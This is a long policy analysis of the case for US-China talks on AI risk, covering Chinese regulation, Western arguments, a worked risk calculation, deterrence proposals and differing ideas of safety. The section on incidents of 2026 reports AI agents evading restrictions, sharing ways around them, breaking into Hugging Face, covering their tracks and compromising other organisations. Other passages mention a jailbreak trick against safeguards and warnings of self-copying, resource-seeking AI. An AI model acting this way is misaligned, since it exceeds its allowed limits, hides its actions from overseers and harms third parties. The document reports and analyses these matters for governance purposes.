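- **External oversight.** Automated tools find where a system's values depart from human ones and correct them, while humans keep the final decision.
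- **Internal motivation.** Developers give the system a sense of self, then the ability to infer what others think and feel, then empathy, so that it avoids harm because it understands harm.

Humans would also have to revise their own values over time. Zeng and colleagues borrow from Wang Yangming, a Confucian philosopher of the Ming dynasty, to describe current systems. In their account, AI has neither good nor evil in it before training and acquires both from human data. Developers then use human feedback to teach it the difference, but it learns this only superficially because it does not really understand anything.

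This is a substantive disagreement with the usual Western approach to alignment, but little of the argument depends on the Confucian material. The case for empathy rests mainly on the philosopher Patricia Churchland's account of how morality evolved from parental care in mammals, and the case for a sense of self draws on Descartes. The proposal also differs from Chinese policy, since Xi wants AI to stay "always under human control", so negotiators could not treat it as Beijing's position.

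### Whether the tradition changes any conclusion

The Confucian tradition is not needed to show that China and the United States can cooperate without sharing values. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020), which Zeng co-authored, reaches the same conclusion using Western political and legal theory. It relies on John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which groups support the same rule for different reasons, and on Cass Sunstein's observation that people who disagree about abstract principles often agree on particular cases.

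ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also argue that misunderstanding accounts for more of the mistrust, and real conflicts of values for less, than people suppose. For example, many Westerners believed that China's social credit system gave every citizen a single score, when it was a patchwork of separate schemes. Many also assumed that China cared little about data privacy, though its police ministry banned 100 apps over privacy in November 2019. These examples are convincing, but they do not show how much of the mistrust comes from error. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements remain over the individual and the state, and over the links between civilian and military work. The dispute over chips is mostly a conflict of interests, which better translation would not resolve.

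The tradition can still help an agreement last, because a rule that people support for several independent reasons is more likely to survive when one of those reasons loses its appeal. Wong has objected that rules reached in this way may be too "thin" to mean much. The objection applies to the idea of human control, which both governments endorse. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, points out that "controllability" in Chinese policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Two governments could promise to keep AI controllable and mean different things by it. They would have less trouble with a procedure for reporting accidents, which depends less on shared values.

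A more serious worry is that governments will use culture as an excuse. Wong's *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) warns that "malignant actors" can justify violating a value such as privacy by claiming that their culture lacks it or approves of state intervention. Wong still argues that even an approach based on human rights has to take cultural values into account. But he explicitly does not claim that the Chinese government's vision of technology rests on Confucian values.

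Chinese attitudes also have simpler explanations. In a *People's Daily* interview translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, argues that Europe and the United States remember the painful adjustments of earlier industrial revolutions, whereas those technologies were already mature when they reached China. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also in the DigiChina forum, argues that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the most general models as a distant concern while China's own models lagged, and have paid more attention as those models approached the frontier. According to Arcesati, Xi's speech in July 2026 contained his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. China's new position in AI can explain such a recent change in a way that centuries-old philosophies cannot. Those philosophies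 probably help the case for talks mainly by giving Chinese officials and scholars a vocabulary for defending cooperation at home.

### How China regulates AI

China had no single national AI law as of early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes three layers of AI regulation: framework laws, administrative measures and technical standards. The framework laws mostly cover cybersecurity, data and personal information, while the administrative measures are narrower and appear more often. In 2026 China introduced or brought into force rules on AI agents, deepfakes, labels for AI-generated content and companion chatbots that imitate a human personality. Regulators have also shifted from writing rules to enforcing them.

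The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees online content. Companies register certain algorithms with it, and public chatbots that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment. According to aisafetychina's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, China's latest five-year plan, adopted in March 2026, strengthens both requirements. The plan also promises to manage risk throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

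On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised to speed up AI legislation. The agency wants safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI and expects developers to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Companies would get transition periods and "sandboxes", where they can try new products under looser supervision. Wang also linked domestic rules to diplomacy by calling for countries to coordinate vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency responses (Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026)).

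The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leaders include Xue, Zeng and Andrew Yao, all of whom have warned that superhuman AI could be deadly, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so its evidence is selective. Foreign scientists can talk to CnAISDA, but the Cyberspace Administration has the power to regulate companies.

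### Whether control of companies makes promises credible

A government that signs an agreement on AI has to make its own developers comply. China already registers algorithms, assesses products and can order companies to change them, and it could use the same powers to carry out an international commitment. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, said that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and on this argument Beijing is better placed than most governments to do so.

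Xue comes close to arguing that China's control over companies makes its promises more credible, but does not say so. He told *People's Daily*, the Party's own newspaper, that no other country is as proactive in guiding AI, that China quickly passes rules when problems emerge, and that "political will comes first" in global leadership. He also concedes that lawmaking has to be slow and careful, so governance tends to lag behind technology.

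China seems to regulate quickly when a product raises a specific problem, and more slowly when a rule would affect the whole industry. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for companion chatbots in December 2025, soon after such products became popular. The general AI law has taken much longer. According to the legal guide Chambers, earlier plans for one gave way to other legislative work. The State Council, China's cabinet, put comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda in May 2026 (MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026)), and six months later officials were still promising to accelerate it.

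Control over companies also does not show that a government wants to keep its word, because a state that can order a developer to stop can also order it to continue in secret. The argument usefully shows that Beijing could carry out an agreement it valued, but it does not show that Beijing would do so.

### The American reliance on voluntary commitments

The United States relies more on its scientists and companies to limit how AI is used. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and academics abroad supported them. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recount, although no government had required it to stop.

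The most important recent example of the voluntary approach is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). By early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). These commitments are more specific than most company pledges, and outside auditors may find problems that a company would prefer to ignore. But Congress has passed no law requiring the companies to keep these commitments. If Washington promised Beijing that American developers would follow certain safety practices, it would be relying on the developers' continued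 consent.

American policy also changes with the president. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents to find subjects the two countries could discuss. One of its most important American sources was Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded after the analysis was finished. A Chinese official could reasonably ask how long any American commitment on AI safety would last.

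However, the two systems differ only in degree. Washington can bind companies, as it did with its November rule on chips, and Chinese companies also make voluntary promises. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, joined the companies' safety pledges at the 2024 Seoul summit, although China did not join the governments' statement there. Under the American approach, employees and outside researchers can also criticise a company publicly and sometimes change what it does, an advantage that the Chinese argument leaves out. A regulator that works mostly in private may never face such pressure.

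### Content rules and catastrophic risk

Even perfect enforcement would reduce catastrophic risk only if the rules addressed it, and many Chinese rules have a different purpose. China's ethics rules put special emphasis on AI with a capacity for "public mobilization and social consciousness guidance", according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*. Such rules help the Party keep political order. A chatbot could refuse every forbidden political question and still help someone write malware or design a pathogen. Lu judged in July 2026 that China "emphasizes application safety and imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the general models on which applications are built.

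The same ethics rules do address physical danger, as they single out highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk. A regulator that already assesses chatbots for forbidden content could also test whether they help with biological weapons, and a duty to report incidents could cover an AI agent that escapes its developer's control. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and to stricter limits on what companies may publish. If that happens, the argument from state control will become much stronger. For now, China's experience with content rules is good evidence that it can regulate AI companies, but weak evidence that it is reducing the worst risks.

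Regulators also lose much of their control once a company publishes a model's weights. Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 per cent of worldwide downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8 per cent for American ones, according to research that ifeng cites. Developers have built more than 170,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Beijing can order Alibaba to withdraw a chatbot, but it cannot recall copies of a model that people abroad have already downloaded and changed. A Chinese promise about dangerous open models would therefore have to take effect before release. Schaefer doubts that Xi is ready to give up open release yet, because it encourages other countries to depend on Chinese technology.

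## Why do Western advocates say catastrophe cannot be prevented without China?

Chinese advocates of talks argue mostly from how states should treat one another and from what Beijing can make its companies do. Western advocates start from what AI itself might do. Their argument usually has four steps:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on a global scale.
2. The harm would not stay in the country where developers built the system.
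3. Competition makes developers and governments less careful.
4. Caution in one country is therefore not enough, and the United States needs China to be careful too.

Sullivan (2026), President Biden's former national security adviser, takes this view in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writing that neither country can safely race ahead without engaging the other on the gravest dangers. People dispute the first of the argument's four steps most. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that out-of-control AI would threaten both countries, but disagreed about how likely it is. The argument can hold despite that disagreement, because even a modest chance of so large a harm is worth reducing. A bigger problem is that the four steps show that Washington needs Chinese developers to be careful, but not that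 talks would make them careful, so advocates have to argue for talks separately.

### The lesson from nuclear arms control

Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated with the Soviet Union under President Nixon, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made an early version of the argument in October 2023. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) draws on the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were hostile but found they shared some interests. Neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Each could suffer if terrorists stole a weapon inside the other's territory, so they told each other how they guarded their arsenals. They banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere to protect their own citizens from fallout, and in 1972 they limited missile defences so that neither would feel pressure to strike first.

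Kissinger and Allison considered the United States and China the only AI superpowers, because no other country had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most advanced models. They thought this gave the two countries a narrow window to agree on limits, and urged Biden and Xi to discuss AI face to face in California that November, which the two presidents did.

The essay also lists three ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Companies lead its development, and they can't be expected to give national interests enough weight. AI is digital, so a rival can't count it the way it can count missiles. It also advances too quickly for negotiations that last decades. For these reasons, Kissinger and Allison wanted leaders to adapt the lessons of arms control rather than copy its treaties.

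They had little hope for a pause. They thought Elon Musk's call for a six-month halt repeated the mistake of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to place all nuclear weapons under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected that plan. They argued that no great power has ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. This is a strong objection to one-sided restraint, but their own Cold War examples show that it is weaker against limits that both sides accept.

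The United States and the Soviet Union could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because few other countries could make them. The United States and China still lead in AI, but anyone can now download a strong open-weight model, which the essay did not predict. An agreement between the two governments would therefore restrict less than it might have in 2023.

### Singer's case for trying again

Scott Singer, who co-directs the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, restated the argument just before Trump visited Beijing. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) relies on existing AI models, whereas Kissinger and Allison had relied on history. Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent had told American banks to prepare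 for AI-driven attacks. Singer expected Chinese models to reach similar abilities soon, after which people could use a model from either San Francisco or Shenzhen to do catastrophic harm anywhere. The hacking tests of Kimi K3 two months later suggested that Chinese models were closer to those abilities but had not reached them.

Singer accepts that the 2024 Geneva talks failed. He and McGuire, the former White House official who favours tighter chip controls, both blame the mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats concerned with export controls. Their agreement makes this explanation more credible because Singer supports talks and McGuire distrusts them.

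Singer thought 2026 was a better time because China had begun to invest in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab, a leading Chinese research institute, had built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. Singer believed both countries now had people who took the worst risks seriously.

One laboratory's tests are better evidence about Chinese scientists than about the officials who would negotiate, but there were other signs of change. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites new guidance from a Chinese technical committee that publicly and frankly assessed the weaknesses of Chinese models. The American position had also changed. By September the Trump administration was reviewing frontier models before release, under a scheme that the German Marshall Fund's *A Small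 Opening for Global AI Safety* calls only nominally voluntary. An American delegation could therefore describe what its own government was doing, which is easier than asking China to act first.

Singer wants only a narrow conversation about extreme risks, beginning with how to test models for them. He rejects any exchange of "chips for safety", and considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition unrealistic and undesirable. The official session in September showed that the two governments could at least meet on the subject, but the disagreement that spoiled the Geneva talks remained. Shortly before the session, China's state broadcaster demanded in a post that the talks separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition", according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

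### What the incidents of 2026 add

Since Singer wrote, a series of accidents has made the argument less hypothetical. In the spring, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a defunct German software wiki and posted there about 18,000 times, sharing ways to get around their restrictions. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, adds that nearly 700 agents coordinated the later break-in at Hugging Face and then covered their tracks. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations in July. The German Marshall Fund reports that Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the limits of safety tests.

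These incidents support the claim that harm crosses borders, since agents from an American company took over a German site without anyone telling them to. The damage was small, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that more capable agents with the same tendencies would be dangerous. He fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of them could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incidents do not prove this forecast, which comes from the head of a company that builds such agents, but they do show that leading developers cannot yet keep their systems within the limits they set.

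Harm could also spread through the economy. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a warning by two other scholars that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would affect the world much as the COVID pandemic did. On this view, Americans have a direct interest in how well Chinese factories are defended.

### A worked example

A simple calculation illustrates how much one country can achieve alone. All the numbers here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that American AI projects have a 10 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe over some period, that Chinese projects have the same chance, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that neither country causes a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, which leaves a 19 per cent chance that at least one does. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

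| Invented case | American risk | Chinese risk | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| China near the frontier, nobody acts | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| China near the frontier, only the US acts | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| China near the frontier, both act | 2% | 2% | about 4% |
| China far behind, nobody acts | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| China far behind, only the US acts | 2% | 1% | about 3% |

When China is near the frontier, a large American effort still leaves a joint risk of almost 12 per cent. Even if the United States stopped building AI, the joint risk could not fall below the 10 per cent that comes from China. When China is far behind, the same American effort cuts the joint risk by nearly three-quarters without Chinese help. The Western case for talks would therefore weaken if Chinese AI fell well behind.

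China lags by only a few months, so the upper rows are more realistic than the lower ones. Its weaker models can do less harm than American ones, but its developers also appear to have weaker safeguards, so the danger from Chinese and American projects may not be exactly equal. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an assessment which found that Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

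### What the sum leaves out

The example's most serious omission is racing. It treats each country's risk as unaffected by what the other does, which contradicts step three of the argument. The value of American restraint depends heavily on how China responds. If American companies slow down and Chinese developers hurry to overtake them, raising the Chinese risk from 10 to 18 per cent, the joint risk is 19.6 per cent, slightly worse than if the United States had done nothing. If Chinese developers instead feel less pressure and take more time, so that their risk falls to 6 per cent, the joint risk drops to 7.9 per cent.

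Talks can help even without an agreement. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), of Carnegie, argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will assume that it has abandoned safety to win. He expects each government to act on its own interests whatever the other does, an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Talks would spread good safety methods and show each side that the other was using some of them.

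Companies within a country also race each other, however. Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". But Thorbecke (2026) observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that American companies seem to feel the most pressure from one another. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, slowed his company's work that month, he blamed domestic competition, writing that no amount of "American competitive pressure" could justify recklessness. If Thorbecke is right, Congress could remove much of the pressure by setting the same rules for every American developer, without waiting for China.

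The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Developers in both countries use similar methods, and some Chinese companies distil American models, so one hidden flaw could appear in both countries' systems. Shared flaws would lower the total risk but strengthen the case for acting together. In the extreme case, the Chinese projects would fail in every situation where the American ones did, and the total risk would be only 10 per cent. American action alone would leave it at 10 per cent, while action by both countries would cut it to 2 per cent.

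Finally, the numbers in each country's column change only when people act, though the example may suggest that catastrophe is a matter of luck. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to comparing AI development to a throw of the dice, because the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models. The useful question is therefore what would lower each number.

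### Engaging whoever leads

Western advocates want to talk to China because its developers are close enough to the frontier of AI to cause a catastrophe. The same reasoning would apply to any other country in that position. Britain and France may share more values with the United States, but an agreement with them would not reduce the risk from Chinese developers.

Western advocates can call for work with China without approving of its government. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, describes China as the top exporter of surveillance equipment and other tools of repression, and still calls for talks on slowing frontier development. It asks only that both sides understand how severe the risks are. The Communist Party mainly wants to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The think tank infers that Beijing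 probably worries more about an American company releasing a model in haste than about its own laboratories. If so, China has the same reason to engage as the United States does, and perhaps a stronger one, since American models are more capable.

Sheehan similarly thinks Washington can learn from China's system for registering and testing models, though much of Chinese regulation conflicts with American ideas of free speech and limited government. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that the United States can work with China on catastrophic risks and still compete vigorously.

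Engagement may still benefit Beijing in ways that Beijing's critics would rather prevent. Kimmel notes that either government may want talks in order to look like a responsible power. This is a real drawback, and it is greater for a summit with a state dinner than for a meeting of technical officials, which confers much less prestige. People who worry about giving Beijing legitimacy therefore have more reason to object to the ceremony than to the talks themselves.

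### The fear that China would stall

Kimmel describes American critics who expect China to talk for years and change nothing. Kimmel takes the worry seriously because Beijing almost certainly prefers the status quo in some fields. One precedent is the agreement the two governments made when Xi visited Washington in 2015, not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls it short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge an intruder's intent.

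China gains very little by stalling, though, if the United States doesn't wait for an agreement before acting. The United States can test its own models, regulate its companies and keep its export controls while talks continue. Sheehan would treat binding agreements as a bonus, and would walk away if Chinese officials wanted only to bargain over chips.

Talks may produce useful information even if they produce no agreement. Former officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that a dialogue would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Sheehan does not expect American negotiators to believe a Chinese official who claims to take a danger seriously. But negotiators can often tell from technical questions whether the other side has thought hard about a problem, which helps them predict what it will do.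 China would learn about the United States in the same way, so each side has to decide what to withhold. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary.

These replies are convincing for modest talks but less so for a slowdown, where American companies might slow their work while Chinese negotiators dragged out the details. The replies also miss a risk at home. Kimmel observes that either government could use talks to stall binding rules, and an American official who disliked regulation could cite the dialogue as a reason to wait.

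### The case for a secure American lead

Others would rather leave China far behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published during the Beijing summit, calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, through tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Anthropic worries that companies test less in a close race, and argues that governments hesitate to regulate. It thinks a large lead would ease both problems and keep the most dangerous abilities from the Chinese Communist Party for longer. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they will go best if the US is in a strong position.

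Anthropic has some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In a test by CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic competes with these developers and gains from limits on them, but the American government ran the test.

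Even if the United States pushed China far behind, the American share of the risk would remain. In the worked example, this reduces the joint risk from 19 to 10.9 per cent, nearly all of it American. The risk falls to 3 per cent only if the United States also uses its lead to be careful. Most of the known incidents of 2026 came from American laboratories, and Khalid points out that no Chinese model or engineer was involved in either of the OpenAI incidents. Also, if Chinese developers reach a dangerous level of ability two years later than they otherwise would, the delay helps only if people use it to build better safeguards.

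The lead may also be unattainable. Anthropic itself put the American advantage at "several months" in May, and the gap appears to have narrowed since then. A Lawfare article on the game theory of an AI race argues instead that the two countries should race less if they are neck and neck. Both sides consider a close race dangerous, but they disagree about whether the United States, which has not pulled clear so far, can do so by developing AI faster.

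In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a different use of American strength. They expect China to refuse any slowdown that would keep it permanently in second place, so they want Washington to threaten trade restrictions to win a deal that binds both countries. Amodei has moved some way in this direction. His September plan keeps the American lead but includes a step in which democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He warns that some steps may be much harder than others.

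### Deterrence in place of agreement

A third group of critics thinks that threats could take the place of a treaty. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. A country that alone had such a system might develop weapons that could defeat every other state, or might lose control of the system. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, using cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. If every country expects this, none gains from racing. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

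MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds. The saboteur does not need to survive a first strike, and the victim does not need to know who was responsible.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims and gives a personal estimate for each, taking the United States as the leader:

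- **China expects to lose nearly all its power** if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 per cent).
- **China then sabotages American projects** enough to delay them by at least six months (60 per cent, if the first claim is true).
- **The United States backs down** and does not risk a world war (60 per cent, if the first two are true).

Multiplying the estimated probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that deterrence holds back American development. The estimates are guesses, but breaking the argument into parts shows where it could fail. China might trust its nuclear weapons to protect it even from a superintelligent rival, or might fear American retaliation more than American AI. The United States could also add computing power so gradually that no single increase seemed worth an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats often work. The United States has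 never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought down its power grid with a cyberattack.

Even if deterrence worked, it would cover only part of the danger. Threatening to destroy data centres does not stop a criminal who has downloaded an open model, and it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face. Deterrence also creates a new danger. One of Delaney's scenarios ends in nuclear war, and critics at RAND, an American research institute, warn that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger, which would exist even without their proposal.

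Alongside deterrence, they want rivals to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage and how a conflict might escalate, and later to accept ways of checking each other's projects. Delaney also thinks a lasting standoff would depend on such checks, since a government that cannot see what its rival is doing has a reason to break out of the standoff first. Countries that relied on deterrence would therefore need to talk about AI at least as urgently as those that did not.

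## Which risks does each side put first, and do they mean the same thing by safety?

The Chinese and Western cases for talks both assume that China and the United States fear some of the same things. That assumption could be wrong if the two sides list the same risks but care most about different ones, or if they use the same word, such as "safety", to mean different things. The most systematic evidence comes from Siddiqui and colleagues, who compared American and Chinese documents to see where the two countries' concerns overlap.

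### What 44 documents had in common

The team gathered 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws and company papers, and read them in the original languages. Most of the documents were from 2023 or later. The team left out international declarations because it wanted to know what each country tells its own people, so the study is a useful check on what the two countries say in diplomacy.

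Researchers read each document line by line and tagged 430 passages that dealt with a risk or a way of managing one. They adapted their tags from a classification developed at Georgetown University, and a passage could carry several. Two authors then separately graded the overlap on each risk and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. A "strong" overlap means that most or all of the material showed the same understanding in both countries. "Moderate" means there were also important differences, and "weak" means most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

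| Overlap | Risk | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users | Both want people to have information about the system they are using |
| Strong | Poor reliability | Both want systems that perform as required |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness | Both want systems to cope with unusual conditions, but the Chinese definition is unclear |
| Moderate | Bias and discrimination | Both name race, sex and religion, but bias depends on local context |
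| Moderate | Lack of explainability | American texts are more hopeful about fixing it |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities | Both mention weapons and malware, but autonomy and persuasion are mostly American worries |
| Moderate | Weak cybersecurity | Both fear the theft of model weights |
| Weak | Privacy | The team gives no reasons |

The row on dangerous capabilities matters most to the case for talks. In 2024 TC260, the committee that writes many of China's AI standards, mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in one standard but deleted the passage from a later draft. A research academy under China's industry ministry did test models for help with hazardous chemicals, but classed such help as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 order on AI addressed how much more a model helps a would-be weapon-maker than the internet already does.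 These approaches call for different tests. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents might be enough to pass the Chinese test, while the American one requires comparing how far a novice gets with and without the model.

The study has several limits, some of which its authors acknowledge. Its 241 Chinese and 189 American passages come from different kinds of speaker. The US executive branch supplied 161 of the American passages, many of them from the now rescinded Biden order, while companies supplied almost half of the Chinese ones. Some apparent differences between the countries may therefore be differences between the White House and companies. The team also didn't report how often two readers tagged the same passage the same way, so we can't tell how much the results depend on who did the tagging.

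The grades also measure whether the two countries understand a risk in the same way, not how much they fear it. Both strong overlaps concern ordinary product quality, which does not need a presidential summit. The list of tags does not include lost jobs, social disorder or politically sensitive content, so the study could not pick up some of the risks that Chinese officials stress most. The weak grade for privacy is also uncertain, because the collection did not cover China's Personal Information Protection Law.

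### What China's list looks like now

The Chinese side of the comparison changed in September 2025, when TC260 and China's computer emergency centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the Cyberspace Administration guided the work, and universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei took part. The framework is not binding, but its first version led within four months to a draft plan for technical standards, some of which have since taken effect.

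The new version covers nearly thirty risks. It warns that extremists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and calls on developers to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of training data. It also warns that open-source models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. A repeat of the study of 44 documents today would probably find more overlap on weapons.

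The drafters also discuss machines that escape human control. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes their warning that after sudden leaps in intelligence, AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humanity for control. They suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The 2024 version already mentioned self-aware AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, but the drafters added a governing principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix that lists human control first.

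The same category of risks includes falling demand for labour, strain on electricity and water supplies, and changing views on employment, childbirth and education that challenge "the traditional social order". Grouping human extinction with the birth rate makes sense for a government that is responsible for social stability as a whole, because both are ways AI could upset society without any one product failing, though a Western reader might find the grouping odd.

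The framework does not rank its risks, but China's binding rules give some idea of the order. Sheehan and Singer say that control of politically sensitive content has driven those rules so far and that this is unlikely to change. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines a Chinese standard that names 31 main risks and puts violations of "core socialist values" first. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard treat support for human rights as a possible threat to state power. When China Media Project asked models from Zhipu and DeepSeek to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, both answered only that the government was working hard to preserve minority cultures.

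China Media Project published this article as a reply to Western writers, including Singer and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who believed that Chinese and Western views of safety were converging. Ten of the 17 Chinese companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024 had also contributed to the standard, so the researchers conclude that the companies probably understood "safety" in the pledge as political security first. This conclusion goes a little too far, because a company can censor its chatbot to get a licence and still worry about losing control of it. The article also appeared two months before Framework 2.0. But the article is right that a model must meet the regulator's standards before it launches in China, and that those standards prioritize political security, though some of the 31 risks also appear in international standards.

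The two sides' ideas of safety conflict directly over AI that shapes public opinion. Some Western safety researchers consider its use by authoritarian governments a catastrophic risk in itself. A chatbot that steers users towards the official Chinese view of Taiwan is a small example of what they fear, but it passes a Chinese safety test.

### What Chinese speakers say they fear

Outside the standards committees, Chinese opinion ranges from worries about work and growth to fears for human survival. The Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to discuss structural unemployment and the gap between rich and poor as well as loss of control and terrorism. His essay appears in a Tsinghua collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In the same collection, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University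 points out that China's strategy documents do not use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can learn and reason across many fields. Lu describes American policy as a push for ever more capable models, with AGI as the goal, and Chinese policy as an effort to spread AI through the economy. A Chinese official who accepts this description could easily see superintelligence as a danger mainly from American projects.

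Another fear is of falling behind. When *People's Daily* asked Xue Lan in a July 2026 interview (translated by Pekingnology) whether China's collective memory includes a fear of missing a technological revolution, he said the concern "certainly exists", but added that China is now in the leading group and has to help find the way forward. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing still gives more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks.

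But in the same interview Xue called loss of control the most worrying of three kinds of risk, ahead of misuse and AI's wider effects on society. He singled out a cycle in which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers, and said this stage "must be avoided". He was speaking in Chinese to a Party newspaper, so he cannot have made the point only to please foreigners.

Other prominent figures agree with him. Fu Ying's appeal at Munich in February 2026 concerned catastrophic risks in general. In May, CICIR, the state think tank, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. It relied on the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads, and gave the American model Mythos as an example of how fast AI abilities are growing.

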